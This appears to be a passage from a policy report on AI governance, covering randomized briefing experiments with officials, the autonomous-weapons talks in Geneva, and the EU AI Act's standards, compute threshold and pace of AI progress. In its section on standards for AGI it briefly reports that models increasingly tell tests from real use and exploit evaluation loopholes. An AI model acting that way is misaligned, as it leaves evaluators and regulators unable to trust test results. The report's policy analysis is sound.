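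Both governments have since changed the institutes' names and emphasis. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more focus on crime and national security. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the Commerce Department described it as industry's main point of contact in the government. Both institutes were still testing models in 2026.

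Government AI testing institutes have two limitations as advisers to legislators. They rely largely on agreements with companies for early access to models, so a company that refuses or delays can leave them with only the public version. They also belong to government departments, so a minister can learn the test results before Parliament does and decide how much to publish. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to avoid this kind of dependence on the executive branch. The British institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which any legislator can read, but the report summarises published research and omits confidential test results.

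### Experiments on informing officials

Supporters of all these bodies assume that better information changes what politicians do. To learn from its record, the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed 18 of its reports and asked current and former congressional staff about them. Such a review can show what readers found useful, but not what Congress would have done without the reports. Researchers can better estimate the effect of information by randomly choosing which officials receive it and comparing them with the rest.

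The largest of these experiments took place in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, reached the mayors through the national confederation of municipalities. They chose an inexpensive policy, sending taxpayers a letter reminding them to pay. Earlier trials had found that such letters raise payments, and the researchers told mayors to expect an effect of about 12%.

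At a convention in 2016, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session about the letters, and 37.9% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls and reached somebody in 81% of the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents reported sending reminders. The researchers estimated that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points. They based the estimate on the random invitations because the mayors who chose to attend might already have been keener.

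This is a substantial effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from about zero to 21 points. Most invited mayors stayed away, so an invitation raised adoption by only about four points on average. The tax officials' answers closely matched the mayors', which makes it less likely that mayors were trying to please the interviewers. Those officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information seems to have spread beyond the people who attended. Hjort and colleagues admit that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

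Their other experiment measured how 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities changed their minds. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their guess towards the study's result, but about a quarter did not change it.

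The researchers compared these changes with a simple rule from probability theory. An official's new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × study result

Here w is the weight the official gives to the study. If a study's reliability depends only on its size, w/(1 − w) should grow in proportion to the number of people studied. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but its ratio was only 1.8 times as high. For two American studies, one 37.9 times as large as the other, the larger study's ratio was 5.4 times as high. The officials gave larger studies more weight, but the increase was too small for the difference in size. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little.

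Vivalt and Coville found a similar weakness among policymakers, development staff and researchers, many of whom they recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. They also gave more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news, which would leave them too optimistic. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of the same tendency in Brazil, although their estimates were less precise for the larger studies. Both experiments measured beliefs shortly after people saw the evidence, so they provide little evidence of what officials would remember a year later.

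Training may make officials better judges of evidence. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned senior Pakistani civil servants at a government training academy to study either a book on how to tell cause from correlation or a self-help book. The first group became more willing to pay for evidence from randomised trials, and responded more strongly to such evidence when deciding whether to support treating children for parasitic worms. This training is closer to technical literacy than a briefing is, because the civil servants learned to judge studies they had not yet seen. But they were on a demanding course that set aside time to read and write about the book, and few ministers or senators have such time.

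### Experiments inside legislatures

The political scientist Adam Zelizer arranged for staff in an American state legislature to brief randomly chosen members on particular bills. Those who were briefed on a bill were more likely to co-sponsor it. In related work, he found that legislators also take cues from colleagues, and that these cues add to the effect of policy information without replacing it. One briefing may therefore influence more than one member. But co-sponsoring a bill takes little effort, and a member might do it just to please a helpful colleague. The trials also took place in only one state legislature, so the results may not apply to Congress, where far more lobbyists compete for members' attention.

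In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a programme in Congress that starts from what legislators already want to work on. Programme staff asked congressional offices about their priorities in child and family policy, matched them with researchers in those areas and helped the two groups keep in touch. They chose at random which offices received this help. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), an account by one of the researchers, reports that legislators in the programme introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence. Their staff also said they valued research more.

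*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that bills with research terms such as "longitudinal study" were 65% more likely to pass out of committee. This correlation may not be causal, because members who write careful bills may also be better at getting them through committee. Legislators may also misread the research their bills mention, and most bills never become law.

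None of these experiments concerned AI, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys on the subject from 2022 and 2023. Many of the local policymakers surveyed felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, yet most supported government oversight. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and Republican support for regulation rose to a majority. The surveys recorded how informed officials felt but did not test their knowledge, and the second is three years old.

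### From tax letters to treaties

The Brazilian result is the best evidence that information can change a decision, but Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was easy to adopt. Mayors already wanted more tax revenue, the letters cost little, and no other town had to agree. The researchers warn that more accurate beliefs may not lead to action as readily when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. A treaty on AGI would be both. A president convinced of its merits would still need a rival government to agree and the Senate to consent. A briefing in Washington cannot secure a rival's agreement, which was missing in 1946 when the Soviet Union refused international ownership of its uranium mines.

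The evidence in an AGI briefing would also differ. Several trials had measured the effect of reminder letters, so an instructor could give mayors an estimate of it. Nobody can test AGI treaties in a randomized trial, so people who brief parliamentarians on superintelligence, as the campaign group ControlAI does, have to rely on laboratory tests, forecasts and comparisons with other technologies. Officials who gave too little weight to a study's size may have even more trouble deciding how much to trust a forecast. The Brazilian mayors also heard from a confederation to which their own towns belonged, whereas AI briefings often come from companies and campaigners with a position to defend.

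The experiments are more relevant to the early stages of a treaty. A legislator can sign a letter, sponsor a resolution or ask a minister to seek a negotiating mandate without any other country's consent. These acts resemble the co-sponsorship that Zelizer's briefings increased. The Senate took a similar step in April 1970 when it voted for a halt to new strategic weapons, but Nixon still deployed the missiles.

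## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to November 2026

For 13 years governments have tried to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. No other treaty effort on military AI has lasted as long. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its five protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 128 parties decide by consensus, even on a meeting's agenda.

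The consensus rule has not always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. But few governments thought they needed such lasers, whereas autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces because they can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams their radio links.

### Definitions and human control

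The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held their first informal meeting in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), open to every party, which first met in 2017. Most delegations consist of diplomats with legal and military advisers.

States spent years arguing over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A 2012 Pentagon directive had already defined it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. British military doctrine used the term only for machines that could understand a commander's intent, which none could do. In 2018 China proposed to count only weapons that nobody could switch off, that killed indiscriminately and that kept learning beyond what people expected. A ban using that definition would have stopped almost none of the weapons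 engineers were building. The dispute over the definition was therefore partly about which weapons each state would have to give up.

Russia argued in 2017 that there was no point in banning autonomous weapons before they existed, according to *Rusia nuk i përmbahet ndalimit të robotë vrasës*, an Albanian summary of reporting by the website Defense One. By September 2026 the Russian delegate was telling other parties about the "big advantages" of these weapons. Russia's shift from calling a ban premature to arguing that the weapons are useful closely fits Collingridge's dilemma.

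Campaigners tried to get around the definition by asking what people do instead of what the machine is. In 2013 the British group Article 36 proposed that every attack should remain under "meaningful human control". But an officer with a few seconds to approve a target on a screen may control very little. American officials preferred the Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. By 2025 the UN expert group's draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegates whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

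The main opponents of a treaty hardly changed their positions in these years. Of the 88 countries at a 2018 session, 26 favoured a ban, while Russia, the United States and Israel did not support one, according to saint-petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding principles. At the December 2021 review conference, a majority of the 125 parties wanted curbs on the weapons for the first time, but The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren't science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reported that the meeting ended with only a vague statement about considering possible measures.

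### What armed forces fielded meanwhile

Some weapons selected their own targets long before the talks began. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself because a sailor would react too slowly. Its targets are missiles, so it seldom has to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The diplomats in Geneva worried more about weapons that would search a wide area for people or vehicles.

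Autonomous weapons may have been used in Libya in 2020. In March 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that drones had hunted down retreating fighters there, and named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which it said could attack without a data link to its operator. newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), which repeats a Reuters story, describes this as the first attack by autonomous drones. But the panel left open whether any drone had selected its own target, and did not say that one acting alone had killed anybody.

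In Ukraine, from about 2023, engineers on both sides fitted drones with software that locks on to a target and steers the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts off the pilot. A person still picks the target, so these drones are not fully autonomous. Press investigations in 2023 and 2024 described two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, that generate lists of suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly separates these from autonomous weapons, because they recommend targets but do not carry out attacks. The two systems raise the same worry about control, since an officer may approve the recommendations without checking them.

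In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It missed that goal, which suggests that armed forces face delays too.

Activists told the Associated Press that by November 2026 drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely rolled out, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), calling the weapons "already a reality". Much of the difference comes from definition, because the Red Cross counts any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, including the Phalanx.

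Outsiders also have little evidence of whether a person or software is choosing a weapon's targets. A pilot might choose a drone's target one day and software might choose it the next, and a video of the explosion would look the same. Satellites could observe flight tests of multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), but they can't see a software update to a drone. So although armed forces have clearly moved faster than the diplomats, nobody outside them can say by how much.

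Several governments meanwhile tried quicker routes outside the UN. In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states later endorsed. That same month the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits, which produced further texts. China declined to endorse the text from Seoul in 2024, and both China and the United States declined to endorse the text from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. None of these texts is binding or bans a weapon.

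### The elements agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, later counted 30 days of formal meetings in those three years, according to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* notes.

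The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It prohibits the use of any such weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, including one whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks for other such weapons. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, for instance through machine learning. Under these limits, a commander might send a drone to look for artillery along a stretch of front for half an hour, but not let it roam a city for days. Each state would review its own weapons, as the draft provides for no international inspectors.

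On 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks, in den Bosch stated for the record how he understood the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. In his reading, a weapon is covered because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It is autonomous if soldiers give it a class of targets, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to hit. If the soldiers have already identified a particular formation and send the weapon against it, the attack apparently falls outside the definition.

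This definition avoids the main difficulty with defining AGI because it describes a function and sets no level of intelligence, so better AI does not make it obsolete. Anews points out that an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

The group, including the United States and Russia, adopted its report by consensus that evening, after a good deal of content had been removed to reach agreement. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, as every earlier version had, and that it no longer explicitly banned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France listed subjects that still needed expert work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Türkiye joined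 the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

The experts had therefore agreed on what an autonomous weapon is and that people must exercise control and judgement, but they had agreed less on what that control requires in practice.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met on 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 such states, including 66 parties to the convention. In October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to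 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained.

On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The objection blocked the agenda, and after six hours of consultations the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. The Russian representative promised "full, positive and constructive support". Delegates had to continue informally and never carried out the review of existing protocols that gives the conference its name.

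InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that delegates argued for hours over a few words that night and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and in 2028 will recommend whether it should be binding. Its mandate uses the word "elaborate" and does not mention negotiation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, Thöni explained that states would write the text first and then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two.

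The roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules argued that the technology was spreading too fast for more discussion. Austria added that without common rules each country would interpret the laws of war in its own way. New Zealand wanted obligations that would apply equally to everyone.

Russia held that existing law already fully covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It saw no convincing argument for new limits and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. Its delegate said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. Israel also opposed binding rules. In earlier sessions it had argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomy might make attacks more precise.

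These claims about precision are plausible for some weapons, such as one that attacks only warships on the open sea. But they are a weaker argument for refusing to negotiate, because a treaty could allow such weapons and ban others, as the two-tier draft would have done.

The Red Cross wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restrictions on the others, mainly because users may not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. After the conference, it regretted a missed opportunity. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

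The result looks worse against the timetable of Nakamitsu's superior, Secretary-General António Guterres, though accounts of it differ. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, says he had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, says he hoped they would begin that year. Nakamitsu said he wanted them finished by the end of 2026, and his own texts support this. *A New Agenda for Peace*, his policy brief of July 2023, recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026. That October, he and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to launch negotiations and complete them by 2026. By the opening day of the conference, he was asking only that they "move towards negotiating".

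### Did the delegates lack knowledge?

Most opponents of a treaty did not object out of ignorance. They included some of the countries that know most about autonomous weapons, because they build them. Russia, the United States and Israel held much the same position in 2026 as in 2018, although eight years of war, engineering and expert meetings had taught everyone a great deal. If ignorance had been the obstacle, the best-informed governments should have been among the first to drop their objections.

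The American request for more time deserves more credit than campaigners gave it. It is hard to say when a system that learns has changed enough to need a new legal review, and France, which was willing to negotiate, also thought the question needed more expert work. Singapore's delegate spoke of "critical differences in the understanding" of the technology. The lack of technical answers explains why the text was incomplete, but the mandate did not have to leave the text's legal status open, because negotiators could have worked on such questions with a treaty as their stated aim, as New Zealand proposed.

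Interest explains more, because a state that expects to gain from a weapon will want to keep its freedom to use it, and the consensus rule lets that state block the other 127. Singapore gave the best argument for accepting this, which was that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that can build and operate these weapons. The argument has force, but accepting it also gives those states control over how fast the talks move. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some governments of "weaponizing" consensus, and Russia's dispute over observers fits that charge, since it had nothing to do with how autonomous weapons work.

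As a test of political literacy, the record has a large gap because it shows what delegations said in Geneva but little about what presidents and ministers understood when they approved the instructions. A better-informed minister might have sent different instructions. That seems more likely in a country without such weapons than in Russia or the United States, where defence ministries had been explaining the advantages for years.

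States that want a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, finishing each treaty within about two years because no single country could block it. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a forum for autonomous weapons. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving the talks, and Russia called the idea counterproductive. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either earlier treaty.

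## The EU AI Act, its standards and the pace of AI, 2021 to 2026

The European Union (EU)'s Artificial Intelligence Act shows how long lawmakers can take to regulate AI even when no government has a veto. Most EU laws need only a majority, whereas a single objecting state can stop the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, and then the elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amend and adopt it.

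### From proposal to postponement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
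| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules begin |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, and its most demanding part still does not apply. That part covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a lift. The companies that provide them will have to manage risks, check training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that these duties were postponed by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. For uses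 such as hiring, they will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The whole Act will apply only in August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The amendment took only eight months, so the same institutions could act fairly quickly on a narrow change when a deadline was close. It began as part of a larger package to simplify digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), and took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, a problem that had spread since 2024.

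### What ChatGPT's release forced legislators to add

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, regulated high-risk ones closely and asked for some openness about others. A large language model does not fit this scheme because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Reuel and Undheim explain that such models enable other applications without necessarily causing direct harm themselves.

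ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission proposed the Act. Governments in the Council had already drafted clauses on general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. Parliament then pressed for detailed duties, and the final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

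The gap in the 2021 draft was only partly unforeseeable. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and it could already write passable text on almost any subject. A well-briefed official could have noticed that it had no single intended use. It would have been much harder to predict that so many people would soon use such a model every day, which made the problem politically urgent.

### How a harmonised standard works

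Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For instance, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but a company also needs to know how to measure accuracy and what to record.

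The Commission requests harmonised standards from recognised European standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. A committee of experts writes a draft, anyone interested can comment during a public enquiry, and the national members vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act's requirements and, if it meets them, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

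That publication gives the standard its legal value. A company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but must then show that their own method is good enough. Parliament and national governments can formally object to a standard after publication, but politicians otherwise have little part in the technical work.

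### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers by early 2026. They explain the law and warn of problems, but they do not vote or write the standards.

It is hard for outsiders to establish who the experts work for, because the committee does not publish its members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, counted 143 members. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% universities and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission instead cited a 2025 committee questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half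 the experts. The two counts may differ less than they appear to, since a self-employed consultant could be a corporate interest in one and an independent in the other.

Companies do not control every part of the work. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays such organisations modest sums to take part. ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, of which AI is one part.

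Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply to the committee the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". Even better-informed politicians would need the companies' help with the details.

Secrecy is easier to reduce. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership. Her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission in November to seek more openness from the standards organisations.

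### Why the standards ran late

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. That gave the committee 23 months, while an ISO standard commonly takes about three years. Parliament and the Council had not yet finished the Act, so the committee began work without knowing exactly which requirements it had to cover. It missed the April deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August, which the committee also missed.

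In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and also found technical problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission's checklist for a final standard requires tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These requirements are easier to meet for the strength of a steel beam than for the fairness of a program that ranks job applicants.

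Adopting an existing international standard might have saved time. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The Commission found it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management because the standard and the Act use "risk" differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which may be a company's own, while the Act is concerned with the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk well in ISO's sense while its software treated job applicants unfairly.

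ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the board above the committee took two decisions in autumn 2025 to support the committee's work. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the original request. The committee was still working on the other standards.

### How late standards delayed the law

Because the standards are voluntary, the high-risk duties could legally have begun without them, but companies would have had to work out for themselves how to satisfy the authorities. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying the postponement was "not about backing down from the rules". She wanted the standards and guidelines in place first.

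The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators replaced this with fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, slow work in a private committee could have delayed a public law further, and companies on the committee that disliked the duties would have had a reason to work slowly.

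The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, attributes the delay to slow progress in setting up national authorities as well as to late standards. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains. TRT World also mentions lobbying by technology companies and concerns from Washington. The missing standards were a good reason to wait, but some who welcomed the delay probably had other reasons.

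The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when suitable standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

Legislators would have gained more from learning how standards committees work and how long their projects usually take than from a course on neural networks, which would not have helped them prevent this delay. That information was readily available in 2023. With it, they could have allowed more time from the start, or asked the Commission to prepare its own specifications in case the committee was late.

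### Does any standard cover AGI?

No European, ISO/IEC or American standard appears to set requirements specifically for AGI. The European standards under development are for high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote in about ten months and the Commission published in July 2025. The code covers the risk that people lose control of a very capable model, which is close to what worries many people about AGI. But following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

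ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard from 2022, defines AGI as AI that handles a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance. Today's chatbots arguably meet that definition, which is much weaker than definitions that compare machines with people. The standard only defines terms, so it imposes no duties.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) describes it as recommendations for governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks of AI. A company could apply these recommendations to a very capable model, but they do not specify what the company must do once a model reaches human level.

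Writing a standard for such models would also raise a problem that is rare with ordinary products. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A reproducible test, which the Commission's checklist requires, would therefore not be enough, because a laboratory could get the same reassuring result many times and still learn little about how the model behaves with customers.

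### The training-compute threshold

For general-purpose models, legislators set a numerical threshold without waiting for a standard. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the total before training ends, so it can serve as an early warning. Reuel and Undheim cite an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations.

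Article 51 lets the Commission change the training-compute threshold as the technology improves. Reuel and Undheim, who feared that better algorithms would make the threshold obsolete, were therefore mistaken when they complained that the final law had no provision for updating it. The threshold works as a first filter, and officials can correct its mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and a developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk.

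A compute threshold can cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, with the number added growing each year. A regulator with a fixed staff would have less and less time for each model unless the Commission raised the threshold.

The opposite mistake is to miss a capable model because its developers moved some of the computing from training to inference, which means running the trained model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now let models generate intermediate steps before the final answer, which takes more computing power but greatly improves results in mathematics, programming and science. A model can also try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

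Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and an automatic test recognises a correct program. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The extra attempts don't change the model's training, so its position relative to the threshold stays the same. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and many tasks have no automatic test.

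*Beyond Training* (2026) uses hypothetical figures to show how computation during use could affect regulation. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or samples many answers. The first model would be at ten times the EU threshold and the second at a tenth of it. None of the threshold rules the paper compares bases a duty on computation during use.

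In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that extra computation might make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. But he adds that many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation hardly helps. Giving 100,000 times as much to a model like GPT-4 might waste most of the extra computation, unless researchers first found better ways to use it.

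Counting inference towards the threshold would be awkward. A developer trains a model once, but millions of users may run it, each for a different length of time. Regulators would have to monitor data centres continuously, and the same model could be below the limit for one customer and above it for another.

For now, the weakness probably matters more for smaller developers trying to catch up than for the leading companies. Bengio and colleagues report that developers still train larger models as well as letting them compute for longer, so the most capable models should usually exceed the threshold. A treaty that relied on the threshold alone would be worse off than the EU, because its members might need years to agree on a new one.

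### How far AI might advance during a negotiation

Scholars of the pacing problem often say that technology outruns law but do not measure the speed of either. For AI agents, we can at least do a rough calculation using a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an American research organisation, times people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

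The number of doublings during a process is its length divided by the doubling time:

doublings = length of process ÷ doubling time

growth = 2^doublings

The doubling time is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 196 days, or between six and seven months, since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Seven months is therefore a reasonable slow case and four months a reasonable fast one. The table applies both to processes as long as those in the Act's history.

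| Length of process | Months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 amendment, proposal to entry into force | 8 | 1.1 doublings, 2-fold | 2 doublings, 4-fold |
| The postponement for uses such as hiring | 16 | 2.3 doublings, 5-fold | 4 doublings, 16-fold |
| A two-year negotiation | 24 | 3.4 doublings, 11-fold | 6 doublings, 64-fold |
| The original Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 5.6 doublings, 48-fold | 9.8 doublings, about 860-fold |
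| Request for standards to the first one published | 41 | 5.9 doublings, 58-fold | 10.3 doublings, about 1,200-fold |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over several years. At METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, a two-year negotiation would span about eight doublings, or roughly 300-fold growth. A politician who hears only one doubling time should ask which period it is based on.

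METR's past estimates show growth of this order, from a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, about the time between the Commission's request for standards and the second missed deadline. METR later changed its method, lowering recent values by up to 20%, which would still leave an increase of about 50-fold.

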